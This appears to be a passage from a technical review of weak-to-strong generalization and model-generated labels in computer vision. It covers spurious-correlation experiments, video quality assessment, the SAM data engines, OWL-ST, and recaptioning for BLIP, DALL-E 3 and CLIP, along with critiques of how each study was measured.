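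$$\text{supervisor: } p_T + s\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + s\,(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2 .$$

Here $s$ measures how far apart the groups lie in the supervisor's features, and $p_T \ge 2$ reflects how much of the noise in its labels the supervisor picks up.

Suppose $p_T$ is 2, $s$ is 20, and minority examples make up 40% of the supervisor's data and 50% of the test data. The supervisor's error is 2 + 20 × 0.01, or 2.2. A student whose images also contain 40% minority examples has an error of 1. If its images contain only 10%, its error is 1 + 20 × 0.09, or 2.8, which is higher than the supervisor's, and more images would not reduce it.

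The mismatch matters because a regression is most reliable near the average of its training data. If a student can't distinguish the groups the way its supervisor does, it learns the supervisor's average prediction over the student's own images. That average is less reliable when the mix of groups in those images is very different from the mix in the supervisor's training data.

If both models instead represent the groups in the same way, the student inherits all of the supervisor's group-related error, $s\,(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2$, whatever its own images contain. This agrees with Li and Cai's finding that a student keeps the mistakes its features can represent.

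The supervisor in this theory makes mistakes only because its labels are few and noisy, and with unlimited data it would learn the true rule. The theory therefore doesn't cover a supervisor that keeps classifying birds by the background no matter how many labels it gets.

The image experiments are closer to that case. Liu and colleagues froze five pretrained networks, including ResNet-18, CLIP and DINOv2, and trained only a classifier on top of each. In each of the ten resulting pairs, the less accurate network supervised the other. The tests contained equal numbers of typical and atypical images.

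| Dataset | Label | What goes along with it | Minority share in the original training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Water or land background | 5% |
| BFFHQ | Young or old | Gender | 0.5% |
| BG-COCO | Cat or dog | Indoor or outdoor scene | 5% |
| ImageNet-9 | Nine kinds of object | Background | 0% |

When the supervisor had learned from balanced data, students did better with more minority images. This held for all ten supervisor-student pairs on Waterbirds and BFFHQ, nine on BG-COCO and seven on ImageNet-9.

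On average, students beat biased supervisors on all four datasets when the students' images had the same imbalance as the supervisors'. The gain shrank as the students' images became more balanced, in 7 to 9 of the ten pairs depending on the dataset. The supervisor and the test stayed the same, so a smaller gain means a less accurate student. Collecting balanced images, which is standard advice for avoiding shortcuts, can therefore reduce accuracy when a biased model labels them.

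Liu and colleagues' remedy is to train the student a second time. They keep the images on which the student is most confident and retrain it on the supervisor's labels for those, with the loss

$$L = \frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p$ is the student's probability for the supervisor's label. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. A larger $q$ reduces the penalty for rejecting a label that the student finds implausible. If the student gives a label a probability of 0.01, for example, cross-entropy imposes a penalty of 4.6, while this loss with $q$ at 0.7 imposes about 1.4.

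Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement, relative to the student's earlier accuracy, ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group improved by 21%. Liu and colleagues report no ceilings for these students, so it is unclear how much of the gap the method closes. They also set aside some balanced, correctly labeled images for validation when needed. If they used those images to choose $q$ and the share of images to keep, the results are somewhat inflated.

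With a biased supervisor, the images selected for high confidence came almost entirely from the majority group. The method thus works partly by discarding images that don't fit the majority pattern, which makes the student's training data resemble the supervisor's again. Discarding these images is reasonable if the supervisor mislabels most of them, but the student then learns little from unusual cases.

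### Students that do better on unfamiliar videos

In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues trained a model to predict how good a video looks to people. Existing models do this well on videos like their training videos but much worse on others. The team used five of these models as supervisors, all trained on human ratings of the same collection of user-made videos. The student was LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, plus a module that detects motion. Four supervisors have between 30 and 122 million parameters. The fifth, Q-Align, is about as large as the student, so that pair is only loosely weak-to-strong.

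Each supervisor scored 27,000 videos from social media, and a student trained on its scores. The team tested the models on five familiar collections of user-made videos and five unfamiliar ones, which include gaming videos, short-form videos, and videos with unusual frame rates or heavy compression. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's scores and human ratings, which is 1 if the model puts the videos in the same order as people do and 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

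| Supervisor | Supervisor, familiar | Student, familiar | Supervisor, unfamiliar | Student, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinimalisticVQA (VII) | 0.817 | 0.818 | 0.490 | 0.515 |
| MinimalisticVQA (IX) | 0.849 | 0.845 | 0.574 | 0.582 |
| FAST-VQA | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.486 | 0.543 |
| DOVER | 0.842 | 0.840 | 0.519 | 0.549 |
| Q-Align | 0.844 | 0.846 | 0.555 | 0.578 |
| Human ratings | – | 0.851 | – | 0.577 |

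The students only matched their supervisors on familiar videos, but every student did better than its supervisor on unfamiliar ones. If the ceiling were 0.577, the score of the student trained on human ratings, the student trained on FAST-VQA's labels would have recovered 63% of the gap. But the student with human ratings trained on different videos, and two students with weak labels scored slightly higher than it did. The social media videos may simply be more varied.

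The gains also come mostly from particular kinds of video. On a collection that varies the frame rate, the average correlation rose from 0.28 for the supervisors to 0.42 for the students. On the two gaming collections, the average hardly changed, and FAST-VQA's student did worse than FAST-VQA on one of them. The student's motion module processes every frame. The first supervisor in the table analyzes only selected frames, and it scored 0.06 on the frame-rate videos. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from the student's design rather than its pretraining.

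### Rankings and repeated training

Cao and colleagues then replaced scores with comparisons. The student sees two videos and judges whether the second is superior, better, similar, worse or inferior. For most pairs, the label depends on how far apart the videos' average scores from the five supervisors are, relative to how much the supervisors disagree. If the second video's average is 6 points higher and the standard deviation of the difference is 4, the gap is between one and two standard deviations, so the label is "better". Above two, it would be "superior". To score a single video, the trained student compares it with five reference videos.

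Because the labels compare videos, the team could also create them by blurring, darkening, compressing or otherwise damaging videos to different degrees. The more damaged copy is always the worse one, so neither a person nor a supervisor model has to label the pair.

After a first round on 500,000 pairs, the student became a supervisor for the next round. The team added 100,000 pairs chosen to be difficult, and did the same for a third round. They chose pairs of damaged videos that the student had ranked wrongly, and pairs of ordinary videos on which the student and the original supervisors disagreed most.

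With the best single supervisor and 200,000 videos, the correlation on unfamiliar videos was 0.591. Using all five supervisors raised it to 0.602, adding the damaged videos raised it to 0.650, and adding a confidence loss and a second round raised it to 0.722. The second round used difficult pairs with new labels, and both changes helped. The correlation was only 0.669 with randomly chosen pairs, and 0.657 when the difficult pairs kept their old labels, which are probably least reliable on those pairs.

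The damaged videos helped over four times as much as the four extra supervisors did, and the labels on those videos are not weak labels. Some of the damage also resembles the damage in the test videos. For example, the training videos included H.264 compression, and the correlation on a collection of H.264-compressed videos rose from 0.455 to 0.552 when the team added the damaged videos. The final model performs well, but much of its advantage comes from information that the supervisors never had.

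The method also uses some human labels, despite the claim that it uses none. Before averaging the supervisors' scores, the team put them on a common scale fitted to human ratings from one of their own test sets. This probably had little effect, since it doesn't change how any one supervisor ranks the videos.

### Where the shift occurs

| Experiment | Supervisor learned from | Student trained on | Test |
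|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged photographs | Undamaged photographs | Damaged photographs | Damaged photographs |
| Cameras, hospitals, years | Original ones | New ones | The same new ones |
| Spurious correlations | Balanced or biased images | Images with a varying mix | Balanced images |
| Video quality | User-made videos | Social media videos | Familiar and unfamiliar videos |

In the first two experiments, the images the supervisor labels differ from those it was trained on. This makes its labels worse, often systematically, and the student learns from those labels on the same kind of image it is tested on. The student's better features don't help much, because they also let it reproduce the supervisor's new mistakes.

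In the video experiment, the larger shift is probably between the training videos and the test videos. The supervisors labeled social media videos, which are fairly similar to the user-made videos they had learned from, so most of their labels were probably reasonable. The supervisors' features failed on unusual videos, while the student's features transferred better. The spurious-correlation experiments also fit this explanation, since students gained most when the supervisor labeled images with the same mix of groups as its training data.

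The severity of the shift matters too. AlexNet's student gained as much as usual on brightened photographs, even though the shift was in the harmful place. The shift may have been equally mild for the video supervisors, but nobody can check this from the published results because the social media videos have no human ratings.

If this account is right, people supervising a stronger model should label the cases they understand and let the model generalize to the rest, rather than label unfamiliar cases badly. Jeon and colleagues' materials could be used to test the account directly, by training the DINO student on AlexNet's labels for undamaged photographs and then testing both models on damaged ones. The student should beat AlexNet by a wide margin. If it didn't, the location of the shift would not explain why the two studies disagree.

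## Model-made labels for detection and segmentation

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, but a detector has to draw a box around every object, and a segmentation model has to mark each object's exact pixels, called a mask. Drawing masks by hand is slow, so researchers in both fields use a lot of pseudo-labels, which are labels made by a model. Two of the largest projects differ in how much people checked these labels. In Meta's Segment Anything project, people corrected the model's masks for several rounds before the model labeled anything alone. In Google's OWL-ST, a detector labeled billions of web images and nobody checked its boxes.

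A labeling model can give a box or mask the wrong class or shape, or it can miss an object entirely. Missed objects can harm the detector trained on these labels. If the labeling model marks only three of the five dogs in a photograph, the detector learns to treat the other two as background.

The usual measure of shape is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two masks share divided by the area that they cover together:

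$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The same error in pixels lowers IoU more for small objects than for large ones. If a 100-by-100-pixel mask is off by one pixel sideways, its IoU is 9,900/10,100, or 0.98. For a 10-by-10-pixel mask, the same shift gives 90/110, or 0.82.

### How detectors train themselves

*Unbiased Teacher v2* (2022) describes the usual method for self-training a detector. The detector first trains on the images that have correct boxes, and two copies of it then become the teacher and the student. The teacher predicts boxes on lightly altered unlabeled images, and the boxes above a confidence threshold become the student's labels. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's, so the teacher improves slowly as the student learns.

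A detector can reinforce its own bias this way. Some kinds of object are far more common than others, so a detector trained on few labels favors the common ones, and its pseudo-labels contain even fewer of the rare ones. *Unbiased Teacher for Semi-Supervised Object Detection* (2021) counters this with the slow-moving teacher and a loss that gives less weight to easy examples. With correct labels for 0.5% to 5% of COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, its detector scored about 10 points higher in average precision than one trained on those labels alone. Average precision (AP) runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The method worked less well when the *v2* team applied it to a different type of detector.

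Pseudo-labels can also be better than human ones. PASCAL VOC, a segmentation dataset, has 1,464 carefully labeled training images and about 9,000 more with rougher human masks that leave out some objects. *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training* (2020) replaced the rough masks with a model's predictions, which produced a more accurate student. The same model's labels for ImageNet photographs also improved the student, even though they assigned objects outside the model's 20 classes to one of those classes.

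### Segment Anything in 2023

In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained SAM, a model that takes an image and a hint, such as a click, and returns a mask of the object indicated. A click on a shirt could mean the shirt or the person wearing it, so SAM returns up to three masks and predicts each one's intersection over union (IoU) with the true mask. The team needed far more masks than existed, so they collected them in three stages.

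| Stage | Who made the masks | Images | New masks | Seconds of human work per mask | Masks per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted manual | People, with SAM's help | 120,000 | 4.3 million | 34, falling to 14 | 20, rising to 44 |
| Semi-automatic | A model for the easy objects, people for the rest | 180,000 | 5.9 million | 34 | 72 |
| Fully automatic | SAM | 11 million | 1.1 billion | 0 | About 100 |

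SAM was first trained on public segmentation datasets. In the manual stage, professional annotators clicked on an object, SAM proposed a mask, and they corrected it with more clicks or with a brush and eraser. The team retrained SAM six times on the new masks, and annotation sped up as the model improved. In the semi-automatic stage, annotators saw images with the masks SAM had predicted with high confidence filled in, and they added the missing ones. These remaining objects were harder to label, so the time per mask went back up to 34 seconds.

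In the automatic stage, SAM received a grid of 32 by 32 points on each image, with further grids on 20 zoomed-in crops to catch small objects. Several filters then removed bad masks:

- SAM's own predicted IoU had to be at least 0.88.
- The mask had to be stable. SAM gives each pixel a score, and the team drew the outline twice, once where SAM put the probability of "object" at about 27% and once at about 73%. The two outlines needed an IoU of at least 0.95.
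- Masks that covered 95% or more of the image went out, as did near-duplicates.

The team also deleted stray specks and filled holes smaller than 100 pixels, and each step changed about 4% of masks. Most of this filtering relies on SAM's own confidence, so it can't catch a mask that is clearly drawn but wrong, or add an object that SAM never found.

To check quality, professional annotators corrected about 50,000 automatic masks in 500 images. The original and corrected masks had an IoU above 0.90 in 94% of cases. In earlier studies, the IoU between two human annotators was 0.85 to 0.91. This comparison somewhat favors SAM because the professional annotators started from SAM's masks and used SAM to edit them, whereas annotators in the earlier studies worked separately.

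In the most useful test, Mintun and colleagues trained SAM on different combinations of masks and measured its average IoU on 23 other datasets. Adding each stage of data raised the score. Training on the automatic masks alone came within about 0.5 points of training on everything, even though the full mixture gave the human-made masks ten times the weight. They therefore released a SAM trained only on automatic masks and left the human-made ones out of the public dataset.

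The human work still mattered to the final model, because the SAM that made the automatic masks had trained only on the 10.2 million masks from the first two stages, which included human corrections.

### Video, and what the automatic labels added

*SAM 2* (Ravi, Gabeur and colleagues, 2024) extended the process to video, where a label has to follow an object from frame to frame. Annotators first masked every frame separately with SAM's help, which took 37.8 seconds per frame. An early version of SAM 2 that carried a mask forward through the video cut this to 7.4 seconds, and the full version cut it to 4.5. A separate group of annotators then checked each tracked mask and sent unsatisfactory ones back.

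SAM 2 also generated tracks automatically from a grid of points, and people checked them. Satisfactory tracks went into the dataset, and annotators repaired a sample of the rest. The public dataset has 190,900 tracks made by people with the model's help and 451,700 automatic ones.

The team retrained the model on the data available after each phase, for the same number of steps each time. The scores, out of 100, combine the accuracy of a mask's area and outline.

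| Training data | Own validation videos | Nine other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 50.0 | 62.5 |
| + frame-by-frame masks | 53.0 | 66.9 |
| + early SAM 2 with corrections | 58.8 | 70.9 |
| + full SAM 2 with corrections | 62.5 | 71.2 |
| + automatic tracks | 63.2 | 71.5 |

The tracks that people made or corrected added 12.5 points on the validation videos and 8.7 on the other datasets. The automatic tracks added only 0.7 and 0.3, although there were more than twice as many. Part of the reason may be that they were added last, when there was less room for improvement. But another of the team's tests also suggests that human corrections matter. A model trained on the 50,000 tracks that annotators had edited most did better than one trained on 50,000 random tracks. Tracks that needed many edits are ones the model got wrong, so there is more to learn from them.

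### AI models that check masks

SAM and SAM 2 segment whatever a person points at. SAM 3 (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) takes a phrase such as "striped cat" and has to segment every striped cat in the picture. A label can now fail in two ways, so the team split the checking into two tasks. Mask verification checks whether a mask is well drawn and fits the phrase, and exhaustivity verification checks whether any matching object is still unmasked.

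At first, people did all the checking. An existing detector proposed boxes, SAM 2 turned them into masks, and annotators accepted or rejected the results for 4.3 million image-phrase pairs. The team then fine-tuned Llama 3.2, a language model that can read images, to predict these decisions. In later phases, the resulting AI verifiers did most of the checking, and people redrew or added masks where the verifiers found a problem.

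Carion and colleagues found that the verifiers agreed with the majority vote of several annotators about as often as an annotator left out of the vote did. The rates were 77.7% for the verifier and 75.0% for the annotator on mask quality, and 81.1% and 81.8% on exhaustivity. This comparison doesn't measure mistakes that most annotators make, because the majority vote counts those as correct.

The AI verifiers made labeling much faster. On food and drink, which neither SAM 3 nor the verifiers had trained on, a person working from scratch needed an average of 90 seconds per phrase. The process took 50 seconds with human verifiers and 23 with AI verifiers. Much of the saving from using AI verifiers came from phrases for things that aren't in the picture, which make up 88.5% of the phrases. The average time for these dropped from 30 seconds to 6, while the time for phrases for things that are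 in the picture dropped from 207 seconds to 152.

Checking masks is also useful on its own, because judging a finished mask is often easier than making one. SAM 3 scored 54.0 on the team's benchmark, where the score is mask quality multiplied by a measure of how reliably the model decides whether the object is present. Adding the verifiers' judgments raised the score to 62.3, compared with 72.8 for people. The gain was 11.9 points on food and drink but only 2.4 on crowded scenes.

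The verifiers also let the team run the whole process without people, which produced 1.4 billion masks on 39 million images. To compare the value of these masks with that of the human-corrected data, the team trained a lighter version of SAM 3 on each. The amounts below are pairs of an image and a phrase.

| Training data | Whole benchmark | General web images only |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 23.7 | 21.5 |
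| + about 765 million AI-only pairs | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| + about 1.5 million human-corrected pairs | 34.0 | 30.8 |
| + about 5.8 million human-corrected pairs | 37.3 | 35.4 |
| + all 146 million human-corrected pairs | 45.5 | 40.3 |
| The AI system that made the AI-only labels | 55.4 | 48.3 |
| People | 70.8 | 63.3 |

Across the whole benchmark, training on a small amount of human-corrected data gave better results than training on hundreds of times as much AI-only data. However, the benchmark favors the human-corrected data, which covers all of its subject areas, while the AI-only data covers one. The last column is a fairer comparison because both kinds of data include general web images. In that column, 765 million AI-only pairs gave slightly worse results than 5.8 million human-corrected pairs. The student also scored far below the AI system that labeled its data, as is usual in distillation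 into a smaller model.

### Successors in 2026

Meta's next release, *SAM 3.1* (March 2026), changed the model more than the labeling. It tracks up to 16 objects in one pass and doubles the speed on videos with a moderate number of objects. Its announcement describes no new round of data collection. *SAM 3D* (2025, revised June 2026) combines human and model labeling to annotate the shape, texture and position of objects in three dimensions.

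Other groups also check masks automatically. *Conversational Image Segmentation* (2026) generates training masks for more abstract requests without human supervision, and acknowledges that masks that pass its check may still have holes or cover too much or too little. In *UniFunc3D* (2026), a multimodal model inspects each SAM 3 mask and accepts or rejects it, because SAM 3 sometimes includes the larger object that a part belongs to, such as the whole drawer when the request was for its handle.

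### OWL-ST

OWL-ST gives up human correction in exchange for scale. In *Scaling Open-Vocabulary Object Detection*, Minderer, Gritsenko and Houlsby (2023) started from OWL-ViT, an open-vocabulary detector, which means that it looks for whatever a text query names. It had learned from pairs of images and text and then from human-drawn boxes. Their method has three steps:

1. OWL-ViT labels about 10 billion web images. Its queries for each image are words and short phrases from the text that came with it, plus a fixed list of common object names.
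2. A new detector, OWLv2, trains on these boxes.
3. Optionally, OWLv2 trains further on human-drawn boxes.

A high confidence threshold keeps out wrong boxes, but it also limits the student to objects the labeler already detects easily. Minderer and colleagues found that strict thresholds gave poor results and that 0.3 worked well. For their main runs, they kept every box above 0.1 in images with at least one box above 0.3. This is far more permissive than most self-training, and it probably works because the labeler's scattered mistakes average out over so many images.

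The labeler's average precision was 31.2 on the rare classes of LVIS, a dataset with about 1,200 kinds of object. A student with an image encoder of the same size reached 44.6. Neither model had trained on human-drawn boxes for these classes.

The student beat its equal-sized labeler by a wide margin, but its score of 44.6 includes the optional third step, in which it learned from human-drawn boxes for the common LVIS classes. Those boxes don't show any rare objects, but the student still learns from them how LVIS annotators draw boxes and which objects they count. The test therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the machine-made labels.

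Carion and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the third step makes a large difference. Across all LVIS classes, they report an average precision of 35.2 for OWLv2 without any LVIS training and 45.5 with some. However, the version trained on LVIS's human boxes did worse on COCO-O, which shows COCO's objects in unusual forms such as sketches and cartoons. It scored 23.9, compared with 42.4 for the version without that training.

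OWLv2 was one of the detectors that proposed the first boxes in SAM 3's development. SAM 3 later scored 55.7 for boxes on its team's benchmark, while the better version of OWLv2 scored 24.5. The team built that benchmark with the same process as SAM 3's training data, so SAM 3's lead is probably smaller on other benchmarks. On LVIS, it was about 8 points of average precision.

### Small objects and mistakes that persist

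Small objects are the best-documented weakness. Mintun and colleagues used SAM to propose masks for everything in LVIS images and counted how many real objects it found, averaged over several levels of strictness. They compared SAM with ViTDet, a strong detector trained on LVIS.

| | Small | Medium | Large | Rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViTDet | 51.7 | 80.8 | 87.0 | 58.3 |
| SAM | 45.5 | 81.6 | 86.9 | 65.8 |

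SAM fell clearly behind only on small objects and frequent classes, and was practically level on large objects. In the video project, Ravi and colleagues checked how often masks made with SAM 2's help matched careful frame-by-frame ones, counting an IoU above 0.75 as a match. All of the large masks matched, but only 72.8% of the small ones did. Some of this gap comes from how IoU is calculated, since a two-pixel error is enough to put the mask of a 10-pixel object below the threshold but hardly affects that of a 100-pixel one.

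The labeling process may also contribute. In SAM's manual stage, annotators labeled the most prominent objects first, and their instructions encouraged them to move on once a mask took more than 30 seconds. They probably left small and intricate objects unlabeled most often. SAM also misses fine structures and sometimes adds small, disconnected false pieces to its masks. Deleting pieces under 100 pixels removes some of these errors from the training data, along with any real object of that size.

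It is harder to tell whether mistakes grow from round to round. Ravi and colleagues labeled their test videos without SAM 2 so that its errors wouldn't count as correct answers. The match on small objects improved slightly between the two versions of SAM 2 that they used for labeling, from 71.3% to 72.8%. The number of masks per image also rose at every stage of the 2023 project. Neither trend suggests that the models were compounding their own mistakes, though people were correcting them for most of that time.

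SAM 3's process looks for the model's mistakes. For a picture of a Siamese cat, it might propose "tabby cat" and check whether the current SAM 3 wrongly masks the Siamese. If so, the image and phrase become a training example with the correct answer "not there". Adding up to 30 such phrases per image raised the benchmark score from 28.3 to 43.0, and nearly all of the gain came from better decisions about whether an object was present. Without this step, a self-trained model would have kept using its false detections as labels.

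SAM 3 does poorly on unfamiliar subjects, such as aircraft types, medical terms and thermal images, unless it gets further training. The exhaustivity verifier also does worse than people in a new subject area until it has been trained on a few thousand human-labeled examples from that area. Before then, it may not recognize an object such as kefir, so it can't detect whether a mask for it is missing.

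### Whether the labelers were weaker

| Experiment | Labeler | Student | Human correction of these labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAM, automatic masks | A slightly larger SAM | SAM | None | None |
| SAM 2, automatic tracks | SAM 2 | SAM 2 | People rejected or repaired bad tracks | None |
| SAM 3, food and drink | SAM 3 with AI verifiers | SAM 3 | None | Human-corrected labels for the same subject |
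| OWL-ST | OWL-ViT | OWLv2 with an encoder of the same size | None | None |

None of these labelers was clearly less capable than its student, so all four cases are closer to self-training than to weak-to-strong generalization. Measuring a ceiling for SAM, meaning its performance when trained on human-made masks, would have required people to mask 11 million images. At the fastest rate of 14 seconds per mask, 1.1 billion masks would have taken more than 4 million hours.

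Human masks might not be the upper limit on mask quality. Given the same boxes on LVIS, ViTDet scored higher than SAM in average precision, but people rated SAM's masks better. Mintun and colleagues suggest that ViTDet had learned the quirks of the LVIS annotators, such as never leaving a hole in a mask, and that matching those quirks raised its score.

The food and drink experiment comes closest to a proper test. Carion and colleagues excluded food and drink from the training data for both SAM 3 and the verifiers, then fine-tuned SAM 3 on one of three sets of labels: its own raw masks, those masks after AI checking, or those masks after human checking and correction. Training on the raw masks helped a little. Training on the AI-checked masks worked slightly less well than training on the human-corrected ones at first, but caught up as the dataset grew. The student also ended up better than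 the system that had labeled its data, so its PGR would be close to 1.

This result depended on mixing in an equal amount of human-checked data about other subjects. Without it, every student did worse and the AI-checked labels fell further behind the human-corrected ones. Noisy Student's results similarly depended on correct labels. The supervisor also wasn't weak in the usual sense, because the model filtering the student's labels was much larger than the student. SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters, and the smallest Llama 3.2 model that reads images has 11 billion.

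At least one segmentation study calls its result weak-to-strong generalization. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025), a student outperformed its SAM-based teacher at outlining cell nuclei. The student is a Mask R-CNN, an older design than SAM, so "weak" refers to the teacher's accuracy on nuclei rather than its general ability.

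A real weak-to-strong test, with a small detector supervising a large pretrained model, would be fairly easy to run because COCO already has the human-drawn boxes and masks needed to train the supervisor and the ceiling model. The results should be broken down by object size, since a student may correct a wrong class label much more easily than it finds a small object its supervisor never marked.

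## Machine-written captions for training larger image models

Captions are a looser kind of label than classes, boxes or masks, because many different captions can be right for one picture. Image generators and models such as CLIP learn from millions or billions of pictures, mostly captioned with text from web pages. This text is a weak label that often has little to do with the picture. In *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, the OpenAI paper on the image generator DALL-E 3, Betker, Goh and colleagues show a jar of rhubarb liqueur captioned "23 (19 of 30) 1200" and a bathtub whose text advertises a plumbing website. Even accurate web text usually omits the background, the colors, and the number and position of objects.

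People can't describe a billion images, so researchers have models do it.

### BLIP's captioner and filter

Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, trained a vision-language model at Salesforce in four steps:

1. They pretrained a model on 14 million images, most with web text and some with human-written captions.
2. They fine-tuned two copies of it on COCO's human-written captions. One copy, the captioner, learned to describe images. The other, the filter, learned to judge whether a text matches an image.
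3. The captioner wrote one caption for each web image. The filter checked both this caption and the original web text, and removed any text that it judged not to match.
4. They trained a new model on the surviving pairs and the human-written captions.

For example, the web text for a photograph of birds over a lake was "from bridge near my house", and the captioner wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset".

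The table shows what the captioner and filter contributed. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO images for which the model ranks a correct caption first. The captioning score, CIDEr, measures how closely the model's own captions match human ones on NoCaps, a test with many objects that COCO's captions don't cover. "Base" and "large" refer to the size of the image encoder.

| Images | Captioner and filter | New model | Retrieval | Captioning |
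|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | Neither | Base | 78.4 | 102.2 |
| 14 million | Only one of them | Base | 79.1 and 79.7 | 102.7 and 103.4 |
| 14 million | Both, base | Base | 80.6 | 105.1 |
| 129 million | Neither | Base | 79.6 | 105.4 |
| 129 million | Both, base | Base | 81.9 | 106.3 |
| 129 million | Both, large | Base | 81.2 | 109.6 |
| 129 million | Neither | Large | 80.6 | 112.5 |
| 129 million | Both, large | Large | 82.4 | 113.2 |

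Each module helped alone, and the two together helped more. The new dataset contains more texts than the original, so Li and colleagues also duplicated the original web texts until both had the same number. Retrieval stayed at 78.3, which rules out longer training as the explanation for the gains.

Less accurate captions led to better retrieval. When the captioner always chose the most probable wording, the filter rejected 19% of the texts and retrieval reached 79.6. When it picked each word at random from the likely ones, the filter rejected 25%, but retrieval reached 80.6. Li and colleagues suggest that the most probable captions mostly repeat what is common in the data, so the new model learns less from them.

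The filter also has to differ from the captioner. When the two shared most of their weights, the filter rejected only 8% of the texts and retrieval fell to 79.8, probably because the shared weights made the filter more likely to accept the captioner's mistakes.

The larger model gained 1.8 points in retrieval, but its captioner and filter were large too. Li and colleagues did not run the weak-to-strong test, in which a small captioner would write captions for a larger model. They did try the reverse, which is ordinary distillation. The large captioner improved the base model's captioning score by 4.2 points, compared with 0.9 for the base captioner.

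BLIP also depends on human-written captions, which the captioner, the filter and the new model all learn from. *Noise-aware Learning from Web-crawled Image-Text Data for Image Captioning* (2022) points this out and suggests that the method works best when clean captions exist for the kind of image being captioned.

### DALL-E 3

Betker and colleagues first trained a captioner on web images and their text, and its captions left out details, as the web text does. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of captions that name only the main subject, and separately on long captions that also describe the background, colors, style and any visible writing. They used both fine-tuned captioners to describe every image in their training data.

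To measure the effect, they trained three identical image generators on the same images. The first was trained on only the original text. The second was trained on 95% short machine-written captions and the third on 95% long ones, with original text for the rest. Each generator then generated 50,000 images from test captions. They gave each image a CLIP score out of 100, which is higher the more closely CLIP's vector for the image matches its vector for the caption.

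Both generators trained on machine-written captions scored slightly higher than the one trained on original text when the test captions were original web text, and much higher when the test captions were long machine-written ones. The second test favors these two generators because the same captioner wrote their training captions and the test captions. The captioner also receives each image as a CLIP vector, so the CLIP score may miss some of the same details as the captioner.

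The team then compared shares of 65%, 80%, 90% and 95% long captions. They dropped the 65% generator midway because it was far behind. Among the other three, a higher share always gave a higher CLIP score, though the scores were within a point of each other. They did not test 100%, so the experiment doesn't show that a little original text is better than none.

Betker and colleagues trained DALL-E 3 on captions that were 95% machine-written. They kept original captions for the other 5% as a precaution, because a generator adapts to any regularity in its training text. If every caption began with "a" and ended with a period, for example, the generator might do badly on prompts that didn't.

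DALL-E 3 also adapts to long captions, so the team had GPT-4 expand short prompts before generating images. On DrawBench, a set of difficult prompts, this raised the share of correct images from 70.4% to 81.0%, as judged by a version of GPT-4 that can process images. The same expansion raised DALL-E 2's share only from 49.0% to 52.4%. The gap between the two generators doesn't measure the effect of the captions, since DALL-E 3 has many other improvements.

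Betker and colleagues say DALL-E 3 is unreliable with phrases such as "to the left of" and "behind" because the captioner is unreliable about where objects are. They also trace its unreliable drawings of named species to the captioner, which invents details. Given a botanical drawing, the captioner often makes up a genus and species, even when the correct name is printed on the page. DALL-E 3 also drops or adds letters when it draws words. They suspect this comes from the part of the generator that reads prompts, which receives whole words rather than letters.

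### Recaptioning a billion images

OpenAI did not release its captioner or data. *What If We Recaption Billions of Web Images with LLaMA-3?* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2024) did something similar with open models. Its captioner, a version of the vision-language model LLaVA with an 8-billion-parameter language model, wrote captions for the 1.3 billion images of DataComp-1B, a filtered collection from the web. The new captions were about five times as long as the originals. GPT-4V rated them 4.14 on average for fluency and fit to the image, on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.71 for the originals.

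They also report that the new captions scored 89.91 and the originals 10.09 on LongCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to long texts, and call this a ninefold improvement. But the two scores add up to 100, as do those for ordinary CLIP (49.57 and 50.43), so they are probably shares of preference between the two captions. If so, the ninefold ratio doesn't mean that the new captions fit the images nine times as well.

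The team then trained CLIP models and image generators on mixtures of the original and new captions, choosing one at random each time an image came up. The table shows results for a CLIP model with 141 million parameters and a small image generator. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO captions for which CLIP ranks the right image first. FID measures how far the generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better.

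| Share of original captions | CLIP: ImageNet accuracy | CLIP: retrieval | Generator: FID, short human prompts | Generator: FID, long machine prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 36.0 | 34.1 | 37.6 | 27.8 |
| 10% | 58.4 | 40.5 | 36.0 | 27.2 |
| 50% | 67.2 | 42.7 | 35.3 | 30.2 |
| 100% | 69.7 | 37.7 | 32.5 | 36.2 |

The new captions improved retrieval only when some original text remained. They always lowered ImageNet accuracy, though by just 0.5 points when 80% of the captions were original. The best mixture for the generator depended on prompt length. FID was lowest with 75% original text for short prompts (31.3) and with 10% original text for long prompts.

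Training on mixed captions improved CLIP most at finding city photographs from long descriptions, where accuracy rose from 50.9% to 87.3%. GPT-4V wrote those descriptions, so higher scores probably reflect familiarity with machine-written prose as well as better understanding.

The captioner is far larger than any of the CLIP models, which have 55 to 414 million parameters. The experiment therefore tests the effect of replacing web text with a strong model's captions and provides little evidence about weak supervision.

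### Why keep some of the original text?

Web text often contains names that a captioner doesn't know or doesn't use. In one of Li, Tu and colleagues' examples, the original caption is "Western Kingbird", and the new one describes a small gray and yellow bird with a black beak. The new caption gives more detail about the bird's appearance, but a model trained only on such captions never learns which bird is a kingbird. ImageNet tests many such names, which would explain why accuracy fell to 36.0% without the original text and recovered to 58.4% when a tenth of the captions were original.

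The length of the new captions may also hurt accuracy, but it probably isn't the main cause. *LAION-BVD* (2026) describes a large collection of video frames with machine-written captions. The default prompt was for only a brief, coarse line per image, but the captions still lowered ImageNet accuracy by 36% while improving image retrieval by 27%.

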